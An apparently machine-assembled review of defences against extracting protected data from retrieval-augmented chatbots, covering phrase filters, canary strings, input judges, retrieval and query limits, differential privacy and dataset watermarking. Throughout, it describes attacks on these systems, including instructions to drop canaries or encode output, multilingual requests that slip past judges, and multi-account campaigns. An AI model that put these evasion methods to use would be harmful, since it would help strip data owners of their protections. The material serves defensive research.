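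A filter can compare meanings as well as words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, propose combining a word-overlap check with a language model that judges whether an answer reveals protected instructions. This suits hidden instructions but works less well for data, because a correct answer has to mean the same as its source. A judge strict enough to block every paraphrase of the Tarbexol entry would also block the answer the pharmacist paid for. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, make this objection to semantic filters in general.

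### Why tables get through

After normalisation, the pay-survey firm's row for Leeds reads "engineer grade 3 leeds 41200 46700 53900". The row has only seven words, so a user can copy all of it without triggering an eight-word filter. The filter could catch a longer list if the model printed neighbouring rows in their original order, but most of those matches would disappear if the user asked for the rows sorted by salary.

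If the firm reduced the run length to three words, the filter would block any answer that listed the two quartiles and the median together, which a customer could reasonably request. It would still allow the median on its own, since that is a single word. No run length separates copying a table from using it, because both produce the same figures.

### What a persistent user still learned

Liu and colleagues tested how much a phrase filter protects besides a source's exact wording. The filter removed any run of eight tokens that matched a protected source. Their test collection had 192 documents, half from Wikipedia and half from scientific papers, and the search returned three documents for each question.

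In the first round, on four small models, 64.1% to 89.1% of attempts to copy documents the user had no right to quote produced a 20-token copy. Much of this copying continued with access control alone, but adding the phrase filter reduced it to 0.0% on all four models. That result is nearly guaranteed, because every 20-token run contains 13 runs of eight tokens, and the filter removes all of them. Copies of at least five tokens still appeared in 15.6% to 26.6% of cases.

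In the second round, an automated attacker had three questions per document. It could use the released text, including any refusals and redactions, to choose its next question. The table shows the results for 40 documents found by the search. "Facts" is the share of hidden test questions whose answers appeared in the extracted text, and "source identified" is how often that text was enough to identify the right document.

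| Model | Defence | 20-token copies, after decoding | Facts | Source identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 72.5% | 60.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Phrase filter | 0.0% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Phrase filter and summary instruction | 0.0% | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 67.5% | 40.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Phrase filter | 0.0% | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Phrase filter and summary instruction | 0.0% | 14.2% | 22.5% |

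On Qwen3-8B, the filter stopped every long copy, but the attacker still recovered about four-fifths as many facts as before. Identifying the source became easier on that model and harder on the smaller one. With only 40 documents, either change could be due to chance.

With the filter on, the attacker had extracted 3.3% of the facts from Qwen3-8B after one question, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. The jump probably came because the attacker switched to a kind of request that the filter doesn't block. A test with a single question would have made the filter look nearly perfect.

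Some of the recovered facts may have come from the model's training. With the filter on, the attacker using Qwen3-8B recovered 62.7% of the facts from Wikipedia documents but only 24.4% from scientific papers. On a separate set of questions, the same model scored 24.2% for correct answers without any documents. A private collection might therefore leak less than the overall figure suggests. However, the scoring missed many facts the model had reworded.

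People who compared answers with their sources found that the phrase filter reduced copying but did not stop it. They judged that 83.3% of answers followed the source's wording closely with no defence, and 25.0% with the filter. The share that gave away a substantial part of the content fell from 50.0% to 19.4%. On Qwen3-8B this share fell from 33.3% to zero, but on Phi-4-14B it fell only from 66.7% to 38.9%. Each of these per-model figures is based on just 18 answers.

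### What the filter costs honest users

In the first round, the phrase filter changed between 7.3% and 16.7% of answers to ordinary questions, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with a short reference answer. The filter lowered the average score by at most 0.011, and about one answer in 20 got a lower score.

The filter therefore lowers scores much less than some other defences, such as the summary instruction, which lowered them by 0.04 to 0.08 in a later test. But long answers score lower even when they are correct, so part of that drop may reflect length. The score also gives no extra weight to the words that matter most, so it may hardly change if the filter removes the kidney cut-off from an answer about Tarbexol.

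A phrase filter is a cheap and sensible defence for a publisher that wants to stop its prose from being reprinted. The publisher should test the filter with several questions in a row. Of the 118 papers in Liu and colleagues' survey, only 11 ran such tests with an attacker who adapts to the replies, and another 31 ran them with questions fixed in advance.

Even so, 108 of the 118 papers report that their defence improved protection. Nearly all the researchers tested their defence against attacks they had set up themselves. The most common test collections were general question-answering sets, which contain little that needs protecting. Of the 15 papers on copyright or data ownership, 11 mainly tested whether an owner could detect afterwards that its data had been used, and none mainly tested whether the answers reproduced the data's wording.

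### Planting strings that should never appear

Xie and colleagues' defence, CanaryRAG, detects copying without comparing the answer with the source. It adds random strings, called canaries, to the retrieved chunks just before the model reads them. A canary that appears elsewhere shows that someone has copied the data. Answers to ordinary questions shouldn't contain canaries, but a model copying a chunk word for word will usually copy them too.

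The software checks the answer as the model writes it, holding back the latest part until the check is complete. If a canary appears, the software stops the answer. Xie and colleagues recommend putting canaries at the start of sentences, so that the software detects the copying before the model has written the whole sentence.

A user who knows about the canaries can tell the model to leave them out. To detect this, CanaryRAG runs a second, hidden model in parallel. This model receives the user's message, one of the retrieved chunks, and an instruction to reproduce the chunk with its canaries. It should do so if the user's message is an ordinary question. If the message says to omit strange strings or encode everything, that also affects the second model's output, so the expected canaries are missing and the software stops the answer to the user.

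The researchers tested CanaryRAG on three collections of 500 chunks each. They used two attacks that ask for the retrieved text, RAGThief and the one from *Pirates of the RAG*, and allowed each up to 1,500 attempts. A chunk counted as recovered if the copy was close to the original in both wording and meaning. The table compares results for CanaryRAG, for no defence, and for a system that summarises each chunk before the main model reads it.

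| Collection | Attack | No defence | Summaries | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor (medical) | Pirates | 97.4% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| ChatDoctor (medical) | RAGThief | 73.4% | 65.4% | 2.4% |
| Wikipedia | Pirates | 78.4% | 67.0% | 5.4% |
| Wikipedia | RAGThief | 49.6% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | Pirates | 71.0% | 43.0% | 0.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | RAGThief | 63.4% | 29.4% | 0.2% |

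CanaryRAG reduced the amount of data attackers recovered by about 96% on average. The attackers could continue after being caught, so a product that closed their accounts would have lost even less data.

Xie and colleagues also used the medical collection to test attackers who knew about the defence. These attackers hid the copying request behind a short harmless task. Some also told the model to leave out the canaries, and CanaryRAG detected 51.8% of these attacks without the second model and 94.1% with it. Others told the model to encode or paraphrase its output, and CanaryRAG detected 23.4% of these without the second model and 95.6% with it.

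CanaryRAG raised false alarms on 0.08% to 0.15% of ordinary questions and hardly changed the quality of the answers. Response times were also about the same, because the two models run at once. In these tests, CanaryRAG needed 1.9 times as much computation as the undefended system. The relative increase would be smaller for a product with a larger main model, because the second model can stay small.

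A low false-alarm rate still affects regular customers. At 0.15%, a customer who asks 100 questions has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Xie and colleagues therefore suggest blocking a user only after several alarms within a set number of questions. If p is the false-alarm rate, the chance of wrongly blocking someone who triggers at least k alarms in W questions is

Σ C(W, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᵂ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to W

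where C(W, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from W. With a limit of three alarms in 100 questions, the chance is about 0.05%. This assumes that false alarms are independent, which may not be true in practice. A pharmacist who regularly needs exact quotations for patients' notes could trigger an alarm each time.

CanaryRAG is designed to stop someone from reconstructing a collection's text, and Xie and colleagues state that it doesn't aim to protect individual facts. They argue that collecting facts through targeted questions is too inefficient for large-scale copying. That may be true if the attacker wants the original prose, but it is a poor assumption for a drug reference because a rival already knows which drugs to ask about. A reply that gives one dose also wouldn't be expected to contain a canary.

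### Checking the question first

An input filter can reject an extraction attempt before the system retrieves anything. In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, a language model checked each question for attempts to extract the source text. This filter blocked most questions from the five attacks that openly asked for copies. It would probably also block the pharmacist's request for an exact quotation.

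The language of the question can affect how well such a filter works. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, tested this with 100 invented English documents, each containing one piece of personal information. They wrote three extraction requests for each document and used Qwen2.5-7B to translate the requests into four other languages. The same model judged incoming questions, with instructions and examples only in English. A second filter checked the answers for patterns such as email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers.

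The pattern filter stopped every leak of those three kinds of information in all five languages. Names and addresses have no fixed pattern, so they often got through. The table shows how many questions the judge blocked and the share of the 40 documents whose names or addresses leaked in response to at least one of the three requests.

| Language | Questions blocked by the judge | Leaked with answer filter only | Leaked with both filters |
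|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Chinese | 97.7% | 62.5% | 0% |
| German | 96.0% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Arabic | 96.3% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| Swahili | 76.7% | 42.5% | 17.5% |

With only the answer filter, English requests succeeded most often. Adding the judge stopped the leaks in English, Chinese and German, but three documents still leaked in Arabic and seven in Swahili. These numbers are small, and the requests were machine translations, so the results don't show how the judge would handle questions from native speakers.

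Li and colleagues suggest that translation may have made the purpose of some requests less clear. The judge received only the translated question, while the model that wrote the answer also had the retrieved document, which could clarify what the user wanted. Translating the questions back into English before judging them didn't help, and the judge then blocked only 71.3% of the Swahili questions. A separate test used 17 requests that had got past a version of the judge with instructions in the user's language. When that judge was also given the relevant document, it blocked 15 of them.

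A different judge, Mistral-7B, blocked far more requests with the same English instructions, stopping 1,498 of 1,500. But every request in the test was an attack, so the result doesn't show how often the judge would also block honest questions. A deployer needs to test a judge like this on honest questions, in each language its customers use, before relying on it.

Even a judge that worked equally well in every language could block only requests whose wording reveals an intent to copy. In Qi and colleagues' benchmark, the question filter was ineffective against the ordinary questions used in the IKEA attack. The publisher built its product to answer such questions, for example "How much Tarbexol should an adult take?"

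## Do limits on retrieval and queries protect a collection?

A rival can get past instructions and filters by asking ordinary questions, but it has to ask a great many to copy the collection. A deployer can limit how much of the collection each question reaches and how many questions each customer asks. These limits slow copying, but some also make the answers worse. How much they slow it depends mainly on whether the rival already knows what to ask for and how many accounts it can open.

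### Returning fewer chunks

Suppose a collection has N = 100,000 chunks and each search returns k = 10 of them at random. After B questions, a user can expect to have retrieved a fraction 1 − (1 − k/N)ᴮ of the collection, so reaching 70% takes about 12,000 questions. If the deployer lowers k to three, the user needs about 40,000.

Lowering top-k helps much less if the rival already has a list of the 3,000 drugs, because one question per name is enough whether the search returns ten chunks or one. The lower limit removes only the neighbouring entries returned with the right one.

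Retrieving fewer entries also makes some legitimate questions harder to answer. A pharmacist who asks which of five drugs is safest for a patient with weak kidneys needs all five entries. The attack studies that Qi and colleagues compare used top-k settings from 2 to 20, but they also used different collections and models, so their results don't show how much a lower setting helps.

### Rejecting weak matches

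An ordinary search returns the k chunks that best match the question, even if the question is gibberish. A search with a similarity threshold returns only chunks that match well enough, so it may return nothing for gibberish.

In their benchmark, Qi and colleagues measured how a threshold affects the retrieval score, which is the share of returned chunks that are distinct. The table gives averages over four collections.

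| Attack | Search text | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Meaningless strings | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random text | Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random embeddings | Tokens chosen to match a random vector | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Tokens chosen to avoid earlier results | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | Natural text, partly based on earlier results | 26.5% | 22.4% |
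| IKEA | Ordinary questions | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold cut DGEA's score by more than half because DGEA's unnatural searches don't closely match any text in the collection. On a medical collection, the similarity between its searches and the retrieved chunks clustered around 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for CopyBreak and IKEA. DGEA is also a less realistic threat than its first score suggests, because it works well only if the attacker has the same embedding model as the deployer.

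IKEA's higher score doesn't necessarily mean it collected more, because a threshold can reduce the total number of chunks returned as well as the number of distinct ones. For example, an attack that finds 245 distinct chunks among 1,000 results scores 24.5%, while one that finds 188 among 600 scores 31.3%. But the threshold clearly did not make IKEA's questions less efficient.

A stricter threshold can also stop attacks that use natural questions. At 0.5 to 0.7, retrieval scores fell close to zero for nearly all the attacks, but the search also missed many of the chunks that honest users needed. This is hard to avoid because IKEA's questions resemble honest ones. Liu and colleagues cite a test by Zeng and colleagues (2024) in which filtering by distance reduced copying but cut the ROUGE-L score of the answers from 0.39 to 0.13. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented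 Large Language Models* reports that thresholds gave only partial protection against the SECRET attack and made the system less useful.

A threshold also doesn't change what the model does with the chunks that pass it. On the Vietnamese medical collection, a threshold reduced DGEA's retrieval score from 39.5% to 19.5%, but the model still copied nearly all the text it received. A deployer can reasonably set a low threshold to reject gibberish, after checking it against real customers' questions, but that threshold is unlikely to stop a rival who asks about Tarbexol by name.

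### Checking permissions before the search

Permissions work best when the software applies them before the search. If it searches the whole collection and then removes forbidden chunks, those chunks take up places among the k results, and the customer may get too little useful text.

*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) considers services in which many client companies share one system but each has its own search index. If the software sends each client's questions only to that client's index, accounts outside the company learn nothing about it from retrieval. A routing error or an index shared too widely would remove this protection.

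The survey by Liu and colleagues also suggests that blocking access to documents is more reliable than controlling the model's output about them. Attackers who adapted to the defence recovered protected information in 4% of the papers that mainly measured access, compared with 38% of those that mainly measured copied wording. Few of the papers tested such attackers, so both figures may be too low.

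The drug-reference publisher could sell its 3,000 entries in ten parts of 300. A heart clinic that bought one part couldn't copy the other nine. A rival would have to buy all ten to copy the whole collection, although copying each part would take only 300 questions. Permissions therefore limit how much the publisher can lose through one subscription, but they don't slow the copying of the purchased part.

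### Putting less data in the context

The pay-survey firm's charting tool returns six medians instead of thousands of salaries. The publisher could build a similar tool that takes a drug and a patient's kidney clearance and returns only the dose. For Tarbexol at a clearance of 25, the tool would return 20 mg without showing the model the dosing rule.

A rival can still work out the rule by trying different clearances. If the cut-off is a whole number from 1 to 128, each well-chosen question halves the range of possible values, so seven questions will find it. With one more question about the normal dose, the rival needs eight questions instead of one. The tool slows the rival down, but honest customers can no longer read the rule and check it themselves.

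Returning aggregates protects the records behind them but not the aggregates. If the pay-survey firm's main product is its table of medians, a rival can copy the table by requesting one median at a time.

Prose needs a different method. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KFS-RAG*, replace the retrieved passages with a short fact written for each question.

1. A small language model reads the question and the passages and drafts an answer.
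2. The software finds the words or phrases in the passages that most influenced the draft, according to the model's internal attention scores. It keeps three candidates.
3. It removes each candidate from the passages in turn and measures how much less likely the draft becomes. The candidate with the largest effect becomes the keyword.
4. A second model writes a short factual statement about the keyword, using the passages.
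5. The main model answers from this statement and never receives the passages.

In the researchers' example, a user asks who made a component that adjusts the mirrors of the James Webb Space Telescope. The retrieved passage also describes the telescope's purpose, mirrors and position in space. The software picks the manufacturer's name, Ball Aerospace, as the keyword, and the main model receives only a sentence about that company and the component. When the researchers add an instruction to print the whole context, the software picks "space telescope" instead, and the user gets one general sentence about the telescope.

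The table shows how often attackers recovered whole passages and how closely answers to ordinary questions matched reference answers, measured by ROUGE-L.

| Collection | Passages recovered: original text | Passages recovered: facts | Answer score: original text | Answer score: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 70.8% | 21.0% | 0.141 | 0.140 |
| Questions combining several facts | 21.5% | 5.6% | 0.593 | 0.474 |
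| Medical conversations | 43.5% | 16.4% | 0.136 | 0.127 |

The answers got noticeably worse only when a question needed several facts, because the software kept just one keyword. Keeping up to three keywords improved those answers but leaked more. Fact substitution added about 0.6 seconds to a response time of six seconds.

Most of the protection seems to come from giving the main model so little text, while choosing the right keywords mainly keeps the answers useful. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the keywords with random words, attackers recovered almost the same share of passages from the first collection, 20.7%, but the answer score fell to 0.063.

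Zhang and colleagues also compared fact substitution with a prompt that told the model to ignore or refuse copying requests. On general questions, the prompt lowered the answer score to 0.093 and leaked about as much as fact substitution. On questions that combined several facts, it scored 0.465, almost as high as fact substitution, and leaked less. The attacker's text had a ROUGE-L score of 0.125 with the source, compared with 0.285 for fact substitution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prompt protects the data mainly by making answers worse, but this fits only the results on general questions. It therefore makes sense to test the much cheaper prompt first, although it works only as long as the model follows it.

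The researchers tested only single questions. A rival who asks for the adult dose of Tarbexol should get only that fact, but can then ask for the cut-off, the reduction and the recheck interval. Copying four facts for each of 3,000 drugs would take 12,000 questions instead of 3,000. A pharmacist who needs both the reduced dose and the recheck interval might get only one of them.

### Differential privacy

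Even averages can reveal a single record. If ten engineers earn £46,000 on average, and nine of them earn £45,000 on average, the tenth earns £55,000. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits such leaks. A system has this guarantee if adding or removing any one document changes the probability of its answers only within a set limit. For two collections D and D′ that differ by one document, and any set of possible answers E,

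P(answer from D is in E) ≤ e^ε · P(answer from D′ is in E) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, with smaller values giving stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, including a document can make an answer at most 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, but up to about 22,000 times as likely when ε is 10.

*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a chatbot. The system retrieves a set of documents and has the model write a separate answer from each one. It then counts how many of these answers contain each word. If the gap between the most common words and the rest is large enough, the model gets the common words as keywords and writes the final answer from them. Otherwise, the model gets no keywords and answers from its general knowledge.

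Each document affects only one of the separate answers, so it can change a word's count by at most one. If the gap is more than two, no single document can change which words have the highest counts. The system adds random noise when it checks the gap, because the result could itself reveal information.

Suppose 50 patient records mention the same drug and 40 of them report nausea. The word "nausea" appears in enough of the separate answers to be included in the final one, which reveals very little about any one patient. But if a pharmacist asks for the dose of Tarbexol, which appears in only one entry, only one of the separate answers contains "40 mg", so the system withholds the figure the pharmacist paid for. *RAG with Differential Privacy* (Grislain, 2024) accordingly presents the approach as suitable for drawing general knowledge from personal data.

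Each question also uses up some of the privacy budget. In *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) use less of the budget by drawing on it only for words that need the private documents. Their method gave useful answers at an ε of about 10 for a single question. Under the simplest accounting, 100 such questions would bring the total to about 1,000, which offers almost no formal protection.

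*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives every document its own privacy budget. A question uses up the budgets only of documents that match it well enough, and the software removes a document from later searches when its budget runs out. In the main tests, each document could contribute to only one question. With a total ε of about 10, the system could answer sets of 100 to 400 questions and usually did better than the same model without documents. An attack that tried to detect whether a given medical conversation was in the collection did no better than guessing.

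Most of these tests used about 20 million Wikipedia documents, so the system could often use other documents after retiring the first ones. The drug reference has only one Tarbexol entry, and the first question about it could retire it for every customer. Wu and colleagues note that if a user repeats a question, only the first answer may be good. They suggest reusing earlier answers, which uses none of the budget. But this helps only if the first answer contained the dose, and a system that relies on agreement between documents would probably have left it out.

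Some designs give each account its own budget instead. Burnat shows that this protection weakens if accounts share their results, because the combined ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of accounts. A guarantee of ε = 1 per account becomes about 3.2 against ten cooperating accounts and 7.1 against 50. These figures are upper limits on what retrieval can reveal, and they don't cover leaks in the model's answers. The document budgets in Private-RAG avoid this problem because a new account doesn't refill them, but one hostile user could use up the budgets of popular documents for everyone.

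Differential privacy could help the pay-survey firm answer questions about general patterns without exposing any employee's salary, but it doesn't suit the drug publisher, whose customers pay to see individual entries.

### Capping questions per account

A cap on questions applies to every method of copying, including asking ordinary questions. If a collection has 100,000 chunks and each search returns 10 at random, retrieving 70% of the collection would take about 12,000 questions. At 50 questions a day, that would take a rival 240 days with one account, or 10 days with 24 accounts.

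Real searches turn up less per question, and RAGCrawler needed about 5 to 34 times as many questions for the same coverage. At those rates, 24 accounts would need roughly 50 to 340 days. But a rival with a list of 3,000 drugs could ask about all of them in 60 days with one account, or in two and a half days with 24.

Some companies have faced far more than 24 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI laboratories that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Their aim was distillation, training a model on another model's answers. At the average of about 670 exchanges per account, a cap of 50 a day would have spread the collection over only about two weeks. Banning accounts one by one did little, because new ones replaced them. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that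 one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Other campaigns stay well below any reasonable cap. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites one that forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. At that rate, those accounts could ask the 12,000 questions in about 10 hours.

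How well a cap works therefore depends on how well the deployer knows who owns the accounts. Unlike a service that anyone can join, the drug publisher can ask for a pharmacy licence and a company payment method, then apply one cap to all of a customer's logins. It could also limit the number of different entries a customer opens each month, because a pharmacist often returns to the same drugs, while a rival copying the reference has no reason to open an entry twice.

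### Finding accounts that work together

If a rival gets past the identity checks, the deployer can look for groups of accounts whose questions follow a common pattern. Khilar tested this on real chatbot conversations, adding 50 accounts that divided a distillation campaign between them. The software summarised the topics of each account's questions, compared them with those from earlier weeks, and looked for accounts whose topics had shifted in the same direction.

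Detectors that examined each account separately caught at most 1% of the campaigns. On 17 later weeks of data not used in the design, detectors that compared accounts caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When the attacker made half of each account's questions ordinary, the best of these detectors still caught the campaign in 50–96% of weeks, but the other two caught nothing.

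However, the 50 accounts made up 14–50% of all the accounts in each test. When cooperating accounts were 2.5% or less of the total, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. An attacker could also make the campaign look normal by increasing activity slowly, which reduced the best detector's success from 98% to 32%. Honest customers can cause alarms too, and in one test a group that was only evaluating the model triggered a detector in about 80% of weeks.

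Copying a data collection might be harder to detect this way than distillation, because the detectors look for accounts that concentrate on the same topics. The main detector in the early tests caught a campaign with a broad range of topics in only 1% of weeks, and a rival who spreads questions evenly over a drug reference might look like that campaign. But the publisher also knows which entries each account retrieved. Pharmacists' searches should overlap on common drugs, while accounts that have divided up a list would avoid each other's entries. Khilar did not test overlap in retrieved entries as a signal.

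Comparing questions works best when combined with identity checks. Khilar gave the software 30% of a campaign's accounts, which a deployer might find through shared payment details, and the software identified 96–100% of all the accounts involved. The test assumed the deployer knew how many accounts to look for, which it usually wouldn't.

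## Can an owner prove afterwards that data was taken?

If a rival copies the drug reference despite these limits, the publisher may first learn of it when a competing chatbot gives answers that resemble its own. Similar answers prove little, because two independently compiled references should give the same dose for the same drug. A false entry planted by the publisher is better evidence, because a rival that did its own research would have no reason to include it.

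### From trap streets to planted records

Makers of maps and reference books have planted false entries to detect copying for at least a century. Some city maps show streets that don't exist, and the 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* contained an invented biography. In the 1920s, the mapmakers Otto Lindberg and Ernest Alpers scrambled their initials to name Agloe, a hamlet they had made up in New York State. A nearby fishing lodge later took the name, so Agloe became a real place that another mapmaker could record without copying. Proof of copying may also not be enough to win in court. In *Feist*, a US Supreme Court case about telephone directories, the owner lost even though the rival had copied planted listings.

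An owner who suspects that a rival's chatbot uses stolen data can't inspect its collection and can only ask it questions. If the owner planted evidence in the data, the chatbot's search must retrieve it, and it must still be detectable after the model rewords it. Researchers have hidden such evidence in the choice of words, in invented records (like the false streets mapmakers add to detect copying), and in false relations between real things. These marks help only after the data has been taken, whereas CanaryRAG stops an answer while the model is writing it.

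### How Ward marks and tests a collection

The method that Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Ward*, propose hides a statistical pattern, or watermark, in the wording.

1. The owner has a language model rewrite every document. At each step, a secret key and the neighbouring tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary counts as "green". Software raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often where several words would do.
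2. The owner asks the suspect service an open question about each document. The questions must come from the unmarked originals, because marked wording in a question can carry over into the answer and make an innocent service look guilty.
3. Software that has the key counts the green tokens in all the answers together. It skips repeated sequences, which would count the same evidence twice.
4. The software compares that count with what chance would produce.

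If the answers contain T tokens, g of them are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

A service without the marked data should score near zero. The probability that it scores at least z by luck, called the false-alarm probability, is 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Jovanović and colleagues require a z of at least 4, which means a false-alarm probability of at most about 1 in 30,000.

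Suppose one answer has 400 tokens and 104 of them are green, where chance would give 100 on average. Then z is 4/8.66, or 0.46, and an innocent service would produce at least that many green tokens 32% of the time. Now suppose 100 such answers together have 10,400 green tokens out of 40,000. The excess is 100 times as large but the random variation is only ten times as large, so z rises to 4.62 and the false-alarm probability falls to about 1 in 500,000.

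In the main tests, the suspect's collection held up to 3,000 invented articles, many covering the same facts. The owner had marked 200 articles. Ward was right every time with GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, and needed at most 80 questions. It also worked when software stopped the suspect's model from copying any ten tokens in a row, so a phrase filter would not hide the mark.

Those answers were long, and shorter ones would require more of them. At 26% green, reaching a z of 4 takes 30,000 tokens, or 75 answers of 400 tokens, or 1,000 answers of 30. The model also has almost no choice of words when it states a dose or a salary, so Ward works much better for articles than for tables. Because Ward rewrites every document, the drug publisher would have to check that no dose had changed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoid this in *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented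 LLMs* by leaving the original data unchanged and adding separate watermarked documents.

### How much of the marked data the suspect must hold

A rival may have copied only part of the collection. If it holds a share s of the marked documents, questions about the rest produce unmarked answers, and z falls roughly in proportion to s. To reach the same z, the owner needs about 1/s² times as much text from the rival, or 25 times as much if the rival holds a fifth of the documents.

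Ward still worked in an easier test, with Llama 3.1 70B and a basic system prompt, when the suspect held only 20% of the marked documents. With GPT-3.5 and a prompt to guard its sources, the first errors appeared at 20%. Jovanović and colleagues call these errors false positives, but they must be missed detections, because the suspect did hold marked data.

The second 20% is also ambiguous. The survey by Liu and colleagues treats it as the share of marked documents the suspect held, but under the original study's definition it is the share missing. The definition is more likely correct, because z was between 6 and 7 in this setting with all the documents present. With only a fifth of them, z would have dropped to about 1.3, and errors would have started much earlier. So in the harder case, a rival might escape detection by leaving out as little as a fifth of the marked documents.

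### What paraphrasing does to the mark

A rival can have a small model reword each retrieved passage before the main model reads it. In *SentinelRAG* (Kwok, Yang and colleagues, 2026), this lowered Ward's z from 3.40 to −0.44 on a medical collection and from 3.99 to −0.27 on a financial one. Both scores were below Ward's usual threshold of 4 before the rewording, so the set-up may have understated Ward's performance. But *RAG-WM* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that paraphrasing destroyed the mark, leaving an average z of −0.04. Both papers present competing methods, which hide the evidence in facts because facts survive rewording better.

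### Inventing whole records

SentinelRAG adds records about nonexistent things to the owner's collection. A language model generates 500 fictional facts in the style of a sample from the collection, such as the uses of a made-up drug called Xylophine-9. A secret key determines which 50 are used, and the model turns each into a document. To test a suspect system, the owner asks it what Xylophine-9 treats, and another model checks whether the answer matches the fictional fact.

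Innocent services matched at most 1% of the time in the main tests, and Kwok and colleagues assume 2% to be safe. If the owner asks n questions and gets m matches, the false-alarm probability is

Σ C(n, i) · 0.02ⁱ · 0.98ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n

Five matches in 50 questions are enough to indicate copying, because a service that hadn't copied the data would produce that many only 0.3% of the time. Services with a full copy produced 39 to 49 matches, and 26 to 47 after paraphrasing.

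The number of planted records matters more than the size of the collection. The table shows the calculated chance that a random partial copy contains at least five of the 50 planted records.

| Share of the collection copied | Planted records expected | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 99.9% |
| 20% | 10 | 97.1% |
| 10% | 5 | 56.0% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 10.9% |

A rival could try to remove the planted records by discarding anything it can't confirm on the web. In the tests, an AI agent with this instruction revealed between 0 and 15 of the 50 planted records, but it also rejected 42–72% of ordinary questions, because private facts are often missing from the web too. Planted records protect a drug reference less, because a rival can check the entries against an official list of medicines and delete the invented Xylophine-9.

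### Linking real things falsely

RAG-WM adds invented relations to the collection rather than invented things. It uses a secret key to pair people, places or concepts already in the collection and to pick a relation for each pair. A language model writes sentences that state the relation, and the software attaches them to the most relevant existing text. The owner later asks the suspect system how the two members of a pair are related.

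Lv and colleagues ask 30 questions and assume an innocent service would match each false relation at most 1% of the time, so three matches are enough to accuse a service. Services with a copy gave 17 to 27 matches, and services without one gave none. After paraphrasing, the average was still 14 matches.

Lv and colleagues also tried to hide the marked texts by adding 2,500 others to a medical collection of 3,633. They made the added texts by combining unrelated passages from the same collection. The share of the owner's questions that retrieved a marked text fell from 100% to 46.67%. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports this as a fall in the watermark's "integrity", but the figure is a retrieval rate. Detection still succeeded, with 13 matches out of 30.

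The assumed 1% false-match rate is a more serious weakness. When Kwok and colleagues tested RAG-WM on clean systems, the rate reached 29% on financial questions with GPT-5 mini. They attribute this to RAG-WM's use of real entities, which naturally appear together in retrieved text. At that rate, an innocent service would give three or more matches in over 99% of tests. An owner who uses this method should first measure false matches on systems that certainly don't have the data, and set the threshold accordingly.

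### Will a subscriber copy the planted records?

These experiments assume that the rival has taken the stored documents. A subscriber who copies through the chatbot gets only what their questions retrieve, so they may never see the planted records.

In one test, Kwok and colleagues examined whether a rival could find planted records by deleting any records that ordinary questions never retrieved. The results also give an idea of the problem here. The table shows what all the available questions for each collection retrieved, at five results per question.

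| Collection | Real documents reached | Planted records reached, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medical) | 67.7% | 39 |
| FiQA (financial) | 39.9% | 3 |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 12.8% | 1 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 4.4% | 0 |

On the financial collection, the questions retrieved about two-fifths of the real documents but only three planted records, too few to prove that data was taken. This follows from the design, because a planted record is harmless to honest customers if their questions don't retrieve it, but then a rival's ordinary questions don't retrieve it either. For example, a rival working through a list of real drugs would never ask about Xylophine-9, an invented one.

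The pay-survey firm's better option is to mark the figures that customers do retrieve. Lv and colleagues describe an older database method in which a secret key sets the last binary digit of selected values. The firm could use the key to decide whether each median should end in an odd or even pound, changing £46,700 to £46,701 where necessary. The chance that 20 of a rival's figures would all follow the secret pattern by coincidence is about one in a million. The mark survives paraphrasing, but rounding the figures to the nearest hundred removes it.

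### The risk to honest customers

The publisher can't alter doses like this, and even invented records are risky in medicine. A language-model judge rated 6% of SentinelRAG's records and 14% of RAG-WM's as likely to mislead someone into a harmful decision. According to one RAG-WM record, vitamin D needs Harbin, a Chinese city, to become active. Planting 50 records in a collection of 1,000 documents changed the search results for about 10% of ordinary questions with SentinelRAG and over 80% with RAG-WM. The answers changed less often.

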